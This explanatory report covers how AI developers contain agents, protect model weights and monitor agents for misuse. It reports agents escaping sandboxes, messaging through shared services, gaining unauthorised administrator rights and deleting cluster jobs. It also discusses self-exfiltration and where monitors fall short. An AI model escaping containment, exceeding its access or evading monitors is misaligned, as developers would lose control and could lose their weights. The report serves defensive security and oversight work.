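The company can make the package server safer in several ways, which solve different problems. It can load the packages in advance and remove the server's internet connection, but agents may still use the server to exchange messages. Giving sandboxes read-only access should stop the messages, though this is harder than it sounds, since OpenAI's agents managed to leave messages with only the access they needed to install packages. Giving every run its own copy of the server separates the runs, but the company then has to maintain many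 copies.

Besides package servers, OpenAI had a web cache that let some research workloads use internet content under central controls. In May, agents in one workload used it to write to outside websites as well as read from them. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the breach of Hugging Face, but the mistake was similar, because in both cases a service built for one purpose also allowed another.

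Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts a more recent case. In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside the company through DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses that almost every network needs. OpenAI had published its plans for a safer network about a month earlier.

Companies can test for unwanted connections automatically. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives the example of a test that runs whenever someone changes the infrastructure code and checks that two machines that shouldn't exchange traffic still can't. This is a good way to catch a direct connection that someone has opened by accident. To find an indirect one, the test would also have to follow what each shared service does with the requests it receives, which is much more work.

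### OpenAI's redesign

Before the breach, OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container environment and controlled each run's network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could browse or install packages.

OpenAI's new design tightens the minimum restrictions on all research clusters and adds further limits for high-risk or untrusted code. Outgoing connections may go only to approved destinations, and the restrictions are meant to cover indirect routes too. High-risk workloads can't have direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service that some of them need. Other workloads may use that service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

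High-risk code must also run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Each sandbox has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another in the cluster's infrastructure. If an agent takes over its virtual machine, it may be able to switch off the network rules enforced there, but the cluster's rules should still apply.

That only works if the agent can't change the cluster's rules too. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries or opening new routes out. Agents with administrator access to a cluster had already created public entry points to it on 19 July.

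Finally, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk workloads can still reach. This is probably the most important change, since the package server was involved in nearly every stage of the July incident. It may also be the hardest to complete, because an agent with no services can do very little research. The cached internet service deserves particular attention because it is now the main exception to the rule for high-risk workloads, and agents misused an earlier version of the same idea in May.

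OpenAI described much of this as unfinished in August. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company had since built offline environments for training and testing frontier models, then used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

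An exercise is a much better way to learn this than another company's incident report. Still, the exercise found the same three kinds of failure as in July, on a network that OpenAI had rebuilt to prevent them. This suggests that a developer should treat a containment design as untested until capable models have spent a long time attacking it.

### Anthropic's clusters and its partners' tests

Anthropic reached a similar design in a different way. In its April security effort, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and tightened the isolated environments in which workloads run. It also retired shared internal services, which removed possible indirect routes rather than guarding them. Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about how these controls fit together, so their strength is hard to compare.

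Anthropic said in its April update that its training and testing sandboxes weren't supposed to have general access to the cluster, but acknowledged that configuration mistakes might sometimes let a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview escape. It was using Mythos Preview itself to look for weaknesses, and judged that the model would be "somewhat likely to fail" if it tried to break out, assuming it had not deliberately held back during the search.

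None of this prevented the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, because they happened in a partner's test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models from using the internet.

It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of rules, and says it follows the same rules internally. By default, a hacking test must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this configuration before every evaluation, a check that might well have caught the mistake behind the incidents.

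Some tests need internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute argued its own do. The rules don't forbid this, but for unreleased models, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

The rules also require testers to have the model test its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, which has no internet connection and ideally runs inside a second sandbox.

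Anthropic wants trials to be long because testers may run an evaluation thousands of times. Suppose a model would escape in one run out of every 1,000. A trial of 100 runs would have less than a 10% chance of revealing an escape, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have a 99% chance of at least one. A short trial with no escapes is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay contained.

Using the same model as both attacker and test subject helps because an older attacker might miss weaknesses that a newer one would find. It also brings back the problem in Anthropic's April assessment, since a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason not to report the weaknesses it found. Nobody has shown that current models withhold findings for this reason, but adding human testers or a different company's model would make the result depend less on one model's honesty.

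### Standard practice outside AI developers

Most of these measures are familiar to network engineers. NIST's catalogue of security controls already includes blocking network traffic by default and allowing it by exception. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes micro-segmentation, which means placing a single resource or a small group of resources behind its own gateway. In a research cluster, the package server and the store of unfinished models would each have their own gateway, so that control of the package server would not give access to the models.

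Large cloud operators are an even closer parallel, because they run strangers' code on shared machines and must assume some of it is hostile. Amazon built Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running virtual machines, to run many customers' short jobs on the same hardware without relying on containers to keep them apart. Google developed gVisor for similar reasons.

A research cluster is harder to divide than a public cloud. A cloud operator's customers mostly don't want to interact with one another, so strict separation causes them little inconvenience. Researchers in one company want to share code, data, models and spare computing capacity, and their agents need many of the same things. Every service they share connects workloads, which makes it useful but also gives a compromised workload a possible route to the others.

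The intruder also differs from the one that many corporate networks are designed to stop. CrowdStrike assumes that an agent is capable and persistent and may act through any channel open to it. The company treats agents like untrusted code, whatever causes them to misbehave, and advises other organisations that use hacking agents to do the same. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this advice, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures support it.

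### Can sandboxes hold as models improve?

The argument against relying on sandboxes is that all sandbox software has flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an engineer's test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, even after the engineer had updated the software. It did not escape from Firecracker during the engineer's testing, but it did crash the machine.

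The test shows that a standard virtual machine isn't enough on its own to contain an agent, and Schneier (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. The test doesn't give a failure rate for a well-run cluster, because it involved one engineer's computer and the agent's harness started outside the virtual machine. Trail of Bits recommends software with as few features as possible, fast updates, a time limit on each agent and a fresh environment for every use.

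In Sabin (2026), *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". A developer can harden its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives, they will search just as hard for holes. Cotra wants minimum standards for making models that aren't motivated to cheat.

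Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that security practitioners mostly blame these incidents on the companies' neglect of basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who are sceptical of many predictions about AI catastrophe, take a position in between. They believe that known methods would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run. They expect additional funding to achieve more in control than in alignment.

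Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question at the end of September, mostly to assess other people's arguments. One detail in his account of the incident favours the practitioners. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it failed to fix a flaw in the server's operating system that had been public for weeks. An update was available, and installing it required no progress in alignment.

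The main reply to Cotra is that no single sandbox has to be perfect. CrowdStrike argues that an agent would have to defeat several independent barriers that fail in different ways. Suppose there are four barriers, and each has a one in ten chance of failing against a particular agent. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000.

That is a large improvement on one barrier, but developers run agents in very large numbers, and 20,000 runs would still be expected to produce about two escapes. The calculation also depends heavily on the barriers being independent. If an agent that gets through the first barrier has an even chance of getting through each of the others, the chance of a complete escape rises to one in 80, or about 250 escapes in 20,000 runs.

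Barriers are unlikely to fail entirely independently. Two of them may run on the same software or share an administrator account. A shared service may offer a way around several at once, as OpenAI's package server did. A model skilled enough to get through one barrier is also probably better than average at getting through the next. Successive runs aren't independent either if one agent can leave what it has learned where another will find it.

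Developers can reduce this dependence, as OpenAI tries to do with two layers of network isolation. Extra barriers also slow an agent down and give monitors more chances to notice it, which the calculation leaves out. A barrier that eventually fails may still last long enough for somebody to stop the run.

There is little evidence about complete systems. CrowdStrike reports that none of its hacking agents has ever escaped its intended boundaries. This is encouraging, but the company doesn't disclose how many tests it has run, and it acknowledges that some of its seven layers may be inactive in a given experiment. OpenAI's October exercise is more informative about individual weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI held that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and was monitoring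 all internal uses of models with tools.

Cotra is probably right that no fixed set of barriers will stay adequate as models improve. Barriers are still worth building, but this is a reason to keep testing and rebuilding them, and to work on models' motives as well. A developer can use the same models that threaten a sandbox to find its flaws, provided that it does so before it trains or runs anything more capable.

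Containment is most promising for training and capability tests, which can often run offline. It helps less with agents that do everyday work, because a sandbox can't remove access that the job requires. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

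It also can't control how an agent uses a service the agent is allowed to reach. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of an agent that could contact only a gym's booking service but could act on other people's reservations there. On a research cluster, an agent might similarly connect only to the approved scheduler and then cancel a colleague's training run.

Some work also requires putting valuable material in the sandbox. CrowdStrike's sandboxes may contain private code or sensitive research, and the company aims to prevent this material from leaving.

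## How are model weights protected from a model already inside?

Model weights are the files a developer guards most closely, but much of the work on a research cluster needs them. A training job loads the weights, changes them and saves new copies, so the company can't deny every workload access to them.

Losing the weights is much worse than losing control of a login. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. For about two weeks they could use models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have trained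 away the model's safeguards and run it on their own machines, where Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

### Access to a model and access to its weights

Running on its weights doesn't let a model read them, since it exchanges only text with the outside. Like an employee, an agent can read the weights only if its tools and credentials give it access to a system that stores or loads them.

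An agent already inside the network is much better placed to steal the weights than an outside thief, because it may have repaired the jobs that load them.

A model inside the network may also have written some of the code that protects the weights. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the risk that a model could insert a hidden weakness into the company's code for a later model to use. The later model could then steal the weights months afterward, in a session that looks unrelated. Anthropic relies partly on code review to prevent this, and reviews security-relevant code much more consistently than early research code.

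The outside thief's one advantage is probably having somewhere to run the stolen model. A model that copied its own weights out of the company (Anthropic calls this self-exfiltration) would have to find a suitable server and either pay for it or steal access. In April, Anthropic thought keeping such an operation going undetected was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. But even if the model never ran, a copy of its weights would be outside the company, possibly with weaker protection, and somebody else could steal it.

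### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, a US policy research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. It defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
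| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these organisations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

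AI agents are hard to place on this scale. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the main July message board outnumbered the people at level 5, but they used the board for only five days and started inside the company's network. Counting people, months and dollars is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous a group of agents might be.

RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would take much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at level 4 for any developer whose models could replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological weapons, or could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this recommendation on its own, because competitors might not follow.

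Its plans for models that can automate research go further by including "moonshot" security projects to find unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, the group that level 5 describes. These projects are planned research, so they don't show that anyone yet knows how to reach that level.

### The published controls

Anthropic's risk reports from February, April and August 2026 list the same ten controls for protecting weights. The table covers all of them except network segmentation and central security monitoring. Anthropic describes what each control does, but the right-hand column is an inference about how well each one would work against an agent.

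| Control | Purpose | Likely effect on an agent already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second employee | One person can't open the weights alone | Strong, unless the agent's session already has approval |
| List of permitted programs on staff devices | Malware can't run | Weak, because the agent's own software is permitted |
| Hardware security keys | A stolen password isn't enough to log in | Partial, because the employee may already have logged in |
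| Approved devices only | A thief's laptop can't log in | Weak, because the agent uses company machines |
| Approved network locations only | Stolen credentials don't work from elsewhere | Weak, because the agent's requests come from inside |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | A stolen session soon expires | Partial, because an agent can do a lot in an hour |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Nobody can save weights outside the company's boundary | Strong, if the agent can't change the restrictions |
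| Cap on the rate of outgoing data | Copying terabytes takes a long time | Strong against copying weights, weak against many other harms |

Controls that limit what anyone can do with the weights, including people and programs that belong on the network, generally work better against an agent than controls that check where a request comes from. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, which should help keep these limits in place. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights that nobody had given them, so withholding a permission may not be enough.

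A second employee's approval covers a request for access, but not everything a program does with the weights afterwards. If a researcher gets approval for an experiment and then asks an agent to run it, the agent may inherit the access without anyone having considered whether it should. It would help to require separate approval for the agent's session, given by a person rather than another copy of the same model. Anthropic has also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, which leaves fewer accounts from which an agent could inherit access.

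OpenAI described some similar controls in the June 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person had to approve access to stored research weights, and outgoing traffic could go only to listed destinations. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI encrypted the research prototype it had withdrawn. Encryption works well for a model that nobody is using, but the chips that run a model need its weights in readable form. In another 2024 post, OpenAI called for hardware that would decrypt weights only inside the chips authorised to run them. That could protect the weights even from an agent with administrator rights over the server.

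Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to set targets. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended level 2 for several dangerous capabilities and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which controls the company has in place.

Carlucci and colleagues assumed that a typical frontier developer has "some combination" of egress caps, approval by several people, hardware keys, segmentation and monitoring, but cautioned that a given company may not have all of them. Anthropic's reports are more useful for judging the risk from insiders than OpenAI's 2024 posts or Google DeepMind's framework, because they also name the attackers that the controls aren't meant to stop.

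### How much does a cap on outgoing data help?

Weights are far larger than almost anything else an agent would need to send out. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the company allows only ten gigabytes a day to leave the environment where it stores them, copying all the weights out would take 200 days. A billion English words take up only about six gigabytes, so the cap needn't disrupt work that sends out only text.

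At a cap of ten gigabytes a day, copying out a two-terabyte model takes 200 days, which gives staff more than six months to notice the traffic. By then the company may well have a better model, making the stolen one less valuable. Both benefits depend on the cap applying to the combined traffic on every route out of the environment. If ten routes each had their own ten-gigabyte allowance, the copying would take only 20 days. The company also has to plan for the smallest copy worth stealing, because a much smaller, compressed model can still work fairly well. A copy a quarter of the original size would take 50 days to move out under the same cap.

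Some routes can't have such a low cap. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, so it has to send the weights to the machines that serve the models. A transfer that would be alarming if it came from a research sandbox could be routine between two data centres. These large transfers need other protection, such as approval for each destination.

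A cap also doesn't prevent harm that requires little data. The signing key that OpenAI's agents stole in July was a tiny file, but it later gave other agents administrator access. The code for a new training method might fit within a day's allowance, even if a research team spent months developing it.

Some of a model's abilities can also leave the network as text. In distillation, someone trains another model on the first one's outputs. According to rud.is, Anthropic's working definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model's performance on high-risk tasks. At 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total one gigabyte, which could leave in under two and a half hours at the rate in the example. The resulting model would be a weaker substitute for the weights, but a cap designed to protect terabytes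 would hardly slow the transfer.

Other harms don't require any data to leave. An agent could delete work, add a weakness to the company's code or tamper with the data used to train the next model. Anthropic disclosed in August that an agent running without permission checks had deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, probably by mistake.

A model could also start an unauthorised copy of itself, with fewer safeguards, on the company's own chips. The cap on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the weights would never cross the boundary where it applies. In April, Anthropic considered its monitoring only a weak protection against this, and expected some help from staff who might notice expensive chips in use without explanation. A cap therefore has to be combined with limits on who can start a model inside the company.

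### Which kind of insider is an agent?

According to Anthropic's February and April reports, its weight protection is meant to stop most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies, as well as "unsophisticated insiders". It isn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who can combine previously unknown flaws into new attacks. Anthropic said that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

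Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. The term covers insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. In this definition, Anthropic doesn't specify whether an insider can be a model.

If it does cover models, which agents it covers depends on their jobs. An agent that can only search company documents would count as unsophisticated, however good it is at hacking. An agent that repairs training jobs would probably belong to the excluded group, since those jobs process weights. An agent that can ask an employee for temporary access might also belong to that group. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data.

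Like the excluded state attackers, an agent as skilled at finding unknown flaws as OpenAI's agents were in July might start without access to weights and then obtain it. On a cautious reading, Anthropic doesn't claim to protect its weights from its most capable agents when they work on or near the systems that process the weights, though its controls might still stop such an agent.

The names of the levels can make the protection sound stronger than it is. Anthropic calls its current standard ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), but this is the company's own scale. RAND's level 3 includes insider threats. ASL-3 appears less strict on this point, at least, because it excludes the insiders with the most useful access.

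The August report didn't change the scope, according to rud.is. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers the scope excludes. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying which six. The redactions are reasonable, because the caveats could help a thief, or a model that later read them in its training data. But they also prevent outsiders from knowing whether the controls most relevant to agents, such as the egress cap, have important exceptions.

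Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and protections against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive, because they block easier ways to get an unrestricted model.

Elsewhere, Anthropic does count AI systems as insiders. Under its July policy, it plans to keep comprehensive logs and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". For models that can automate research, the policy also recommends that developers show that even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. To meet this standard, a developer could no longer leave sophisticated insiders out of scope.

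### What if a model tried to copy itself out?

In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated its security controls for the weights, together with sandboxing and monitoring, as a weak mitigating factor against self-exfiltration. The company relied more on the absence of any sign that the model had hidden goals, and on its own judgment that an escaped copy could do only limited damage.

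Anthropic considered any single attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed", and expected to detect failed attempts before the model could make many more. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and staff notice 90% of failures and stop the model. The chance that it eventually succeeds is then about 22%. If they notice only half of the failures, the chance rises to 33%. Better detection of failed attempts brings the risk down towards 20%, but going any lower requires stronger barriers or interrupting the copying before it finishes, which is where a slow transfer rate helps most.

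Anthropic's argument about limited damage is more doubtful. The company suggested that the benefit of catching Claude trying to escape arguably outweighed the harm if it succeeded. Catching a model would provide valuable evidence about its motives. But Anthropic also recognised that others might find an escaped copy easier to steal and could then use it however they liked, even if the model itself achieved nothing.

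The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced by similar arguments in the August report. He doubted that Anthropic could reliably stop future self-exfiltration attempts, and saw no reason to assume that little harm would follow if Model 2, the stronger model Anthropic keeps for internal use, escaped. The April argument depended heavily on what Mythos Preview couldn't yet do, so Anthropic can't simply apply it to a more capable model.

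## How do developers detect and stop an agent that misuses its access?

A sandbox or a slow transfer rate gives a developer time to react, but only if somebody notices what the agent is doing. Companies have the same problem with employees, and many of the signs they look for apply to agents too.

### What insider-threat programmes watch for

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, which has studied insider cases for more than two decades, advises organisations to establish what normal activity looks like on their networks and among their staff so they can spot anything unusual. Activity worth investigating includes a claims handler opening thousands of files in one night, a new administrator account that nobody requested, and a large transfer of data to an outside address just before an employee resigns.

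An agent asked to analyse test scores has no reason to create accounts or send gigabytes of data elsewhere. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts on the package server within nine minutes, according to OpenAI's technical report. Responders found an unauthorised account there nine days later. An automatic alert for every new administrator account is an old, inexpensive precaution, and it might have exposed the break-in much sooner. A similarly conventional alert, triggered by unusual requests to the company's identity systems, finally led OpenAI to stop the tests on 19 July.

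Normal activity is harder to define for an agent than for an employee. Employees have regular hours and fairly stable jobs, while an agent may repair a training run in one session and search documents in the next, at any hour. Comparing an agent's actions with its current task probably makes more sense than comparing them with its account's history. The task records used for access checks would help with this comparison.

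CISA's guidance also relies on coworkers, who may notice a problem before any software does. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the employee who uses its work. Anthropic counts this as a form of monitoring, because its staff know the mistakes its models often make and have good reason to check for them. But they can't read everything the agents produce, so most monitoring has to be automatic.

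### Logging actions and reasoning

A developer can often record an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. An employer's logs might show that somebody deleted 500 files, but not why. An agent's reasoning may show whether it thought the files were its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the degree that its actions, outputs and other evidence let people tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI cautions that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

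A monitor may need to examine a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of entire sessions and let users see and control more of what the model was doing.

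A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only while it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic tries not to score this reasoning during training, since that could teach a model to hide its real thinking. This year it found that several configuration mistakes had caused it to score the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore still need older signs, such as new accounts and unusual traffic, which don't depend on what a model writes.

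Developers also need to log what their agents do. According to ai.rud.is (2026), the Anthropic agent that deleted a large number of cluster jobs was working for an employee whose AI use the company didn't log, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and only nine or ten true ones.

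The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one session in 100,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About one alarm in 1,050 would then be correct. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the company would need more than 200 people working full time to check them all.

Catching more of the harmful sessions would barely change the share of alarms that are false. A detector that missed none would add one true alarm every two days and leave all the false ones. Cutting the share of harmless sessions it flags from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day, but still only about one alarm in 100 would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only one harmless session in about 105,000.

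These numbers are invented, but a real search can be even more lopsided. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first stage of a search of 481 million transcripts sent just under 2% of them to Claude for review. Claude found no cases as serious as the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Those four amount to one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed.

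Developers can reduce false alarms by looking for actions that almost never happen by accident. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires". An example from ordinary network security is a decoy password that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to log in with it deserves attention. Such tripwires rarely raise false alarms, but they cover only the few places where the company has set them.

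### Second reviews and severity levels

The more general solution is to review the flagged sessions again with a slower, more careful monitor. This is practical because the first detector has already removed 99% of the traffic. Suppose each later stage keeps 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmless sessions left | Harmful sessions left | Share that is harmful |
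|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 999,990 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the first detector | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| After a second review | 500 | 9.0 | 1 in 56 |
| After a third review | 25 | 8.6 | 1 in 4 |

People could check the remaining 34 or so cases in a day. But the company now misses 1.4 harmful sessions a day on average instead of 0.5. The calculation assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If the same model does all the reviewing, something that misled it the first time may well mislead it again, and the later stages would then remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

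Anthropic's April 2026 figures for its employees' agents show a similar pattern. Its first-stage monitors flagged roughly 1% of the internal traffic they covered. For one of the two main monitors, a second stage removed 95% of the flags, and a summarising tool then passed about 30 cases a week to a researcher. The system detected several of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions inside the company. The model also twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, which Anthropic thinks was probably because the second stage focused on more serious risks.

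Human reviewers can also dismiss real warnings. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so some of the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

Severity levels help developers decide which alerts can wait. A monitor might assign a 90% probability that one agent has ignored a formatting instruction and only a 10% probability that another is copying model weights, but the second alert is far more urgent. OpenAI's technical report describes a framework, still in development in August, that would set a response for each level. It would cover behaviours such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls.

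The response can also depend on how much a false alarm would disrupt work. A developer can block a single command on fairly weak evidence, because doing so interrupts one agent only for a moment. Stopping a training run that has taken weeks to prepare requires stronger evidence, or at least a quick way to resume the run.

### What the monitors cover

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. First, probes inspect the model's internal activity. A model then reviews flagged cases, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. In August, the company reported that the probes ran on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produced. The later layers check actions, any available reasoning and the full session for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destruction.

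This system mostly alerts people, whereas Anthropic has added a classifier that also blocks actions. It runs during the company's tests and checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has deployed a similar version in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. In August, some of these environments were still paused until staff could review them by hand, and others were waiting for an updated classifier.

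Blocking matters most for harm that can't be undone. For other harm, monitoring after the fact can still work, because a misaligned model would probably misbehave more than once. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful acts and its misses are independent, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of five, and the developer could then search for the rest. Catching a later act would help little if the monitor had already missed a theft of the model's weights.

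The worst incidents of 2026 came from training and tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic were monitoring some of their tests less closely than their employees' agents. OpenAI had concentrated on its staff's use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not monitor all of the other training and test runs in which models used tools. In April, Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most tests. The company had separate monitors for training and logged nearly everything, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

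OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 7 August, whenever Astra used tools, including in employees' everyday work. Anthropic has also widened its offline monitoring, and it asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. Testers have to give their monitor the scope of the exercise so that it can distinguish an attack on the assigned target, which is part of a hacking test, from the same attack on a neighbouring server, which is an incident.

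*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside review by METR and Redwood Research staff. The review found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but did not assess the changes then in progress.

### Who can stop a run, and how fast?

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

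The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. In June, on-call staff identified what the agents were doing but let the test go on. Under the new rule, doubt about whether the behaviour was serious would have been a reason to stop. The rule relies on good filtering beforehand. If only one in 1,000 alarms that reached staff were real, they would either pause research constantly or learn to clear alarms without looking closely.

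Anyone who is paged can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. That would have been useful in July, when the most serious alerts came on weekends.

In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to carry out a decision to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how this works. The monitors send the system the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the inference server checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers keep permissions temporarily in memory, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

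This is a sensible place to intervene because a model can act only by producing text. Without new text, the agent can't choose another step, whatever access it has gained elsewhere. If the control system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs until it works again. A failure could interrupt a lot of research, but it wouldn't leave agents running without a way to stop them. By November the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads, and the company was extending it to others.

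If everyone took all the time allowed, a little over an hour could pass between the monitors flagging a problem and the model's last output. Most of that time is for people to notice the problem and decide what to do. This would be a large improvement on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the tests. Agents can still do a great deal in an hour, so the fastest kinds of harm need an automatic block.

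### Removing access and keeping evidence

Stopping the model leaves behind any programs it has started, accounts it has created and passwords it has copied, so responders have to deal with those separately, as OpenAI's responders did on 20 July. OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

Developers can easily miss something during this work. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using the suspect family of research models was shut down. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still in use, though with little traffic. A central list of running workloads should make such a search much more reliable, and may prove as useful as the 35-second stop.

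Responders need to preserve evidence before they clean up. When OpenAI took the compromised package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage so it could rebuild the server without losing the record of what agents had done there. On 20 July, it preserved files that agents had left on an outside company's service, which helped connect its tests to the Hugging Face breach. Deleting the files at once might have delayed that discovery.

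Logs are safest where agents can't change them. None of the tampering attempts that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used.

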